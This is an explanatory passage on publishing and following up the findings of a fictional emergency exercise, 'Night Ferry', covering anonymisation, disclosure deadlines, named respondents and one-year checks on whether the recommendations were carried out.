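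Removing one sentence may not be enough. The draft report thanks the grid operator by name and says elsewhere that "one essential service" had a weak backup system. The hospital group is the only other essential service in the exercise, so a reader could narrow the problem down to two organisations. Before publication, someone who did not write the report reads all the public parts together and tries to work out what is missing. The institute then removes the organisations' names and the remark about the backup.

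### Deadlines and answers

Restricted information needs a review date because secrecy becomes less useful over time. Suppose outsiders have a 3 percent chance each month of discovering the login problem. The chance that someone has found it is about 9 percent after three months (1 − 0.97³) and 31 percent after a year (1 − 0.97¹²). If the operator has still done nothing by then, the institute's silence protects the operator's reputation more than it protects the power supply.

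The institute must also decide what happens if nobody responds by the deadline. It publishes findings 1 to 3 after four weeks unless an official gives a specific written reason to wait, and it allows only one four-week extension. Publishing finding 4 automatically would be reckless, so if the operator has not fixed the problem after 90 days, the institute asks the energy regulator to intervene and sets another review date.

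Four weeks is enough for a short list of findings, but a full report takes longer. The UK government aims to publish the findings of its largest civil emergency exercises within three months, with exceptions for reasons such as national security. But it says a public report may take up to 12 months to produce, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. An organiser can avoid this conflict by setting a separate, earlier deadline for the findings than for the full analysis.

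Each finding also needs somebody who must respond to it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* asks governments to publish the steps they will take after an exercise and which body will take each one. Night Ferry also names a post within the body, because a ministry can agree to something without anyone in it doing the work. The head of the government's emergencies office responds to finding 1, the health service's chief executive to finding 2, the government's communications director to finding 3 and the grid operator's head of security to finding 4.

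A university cannot make these people reply, so it asks each organisation to nominate someone to respond before the exercise, as a condition of taking part. It also publishes any failure to answer findings 1 to 3. The nominees can accept a finding, reject it or ask for more evidence, but they have to give a reason. Rejection may well be correct, because a single exercise is weak evidence about what would happen in a real crisis. The communications director rejects finding 3 because the law already requires officials to announce such an incident within 24 hours, which the players did not know. The institute publishes this explanation beside the finding and corrects the briefing before the next run.

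A year later, somebody who did not help run Night Ferry checks what has changed, and does not count "We accepted the recommendation" as evidence. For finding 1, the checker asks for the document that gives one ministry the power to order a shutdown. The checker then puts the original problem to six officials who did not take part and asks whom they would call. Five name the right ministry, and the one who does not has only just started the job.

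Organisers can also test a remedy in another exercise. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* page describes how the agency used lessons from its exercises to develop a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. In its second exercise, the agency tested a draft with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. Night Ferry's organisers could give new players the signed order and see whether the cloud company receives a clear instruction.

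The grid operator moves its backup control room to a separate login service after 80 days. At the 90-day review, the institute publishes a general warning that essential services should not use the same login supplier for their main and backup systems. It still does not name the operator, because naming it would add nothing to the lesson and discourage other companies from speaking openly.

Finding 2 goes less well. The health service's chief executive accepts it but leaves the job five months later, and the successor has never heard of Night Ferry. At the one-year check, there is still no procedure for warning hospitals. The institute publicly reports the lack of progress, sends the finding to the new chief executive and asks a parliamentary committee to follow it up.
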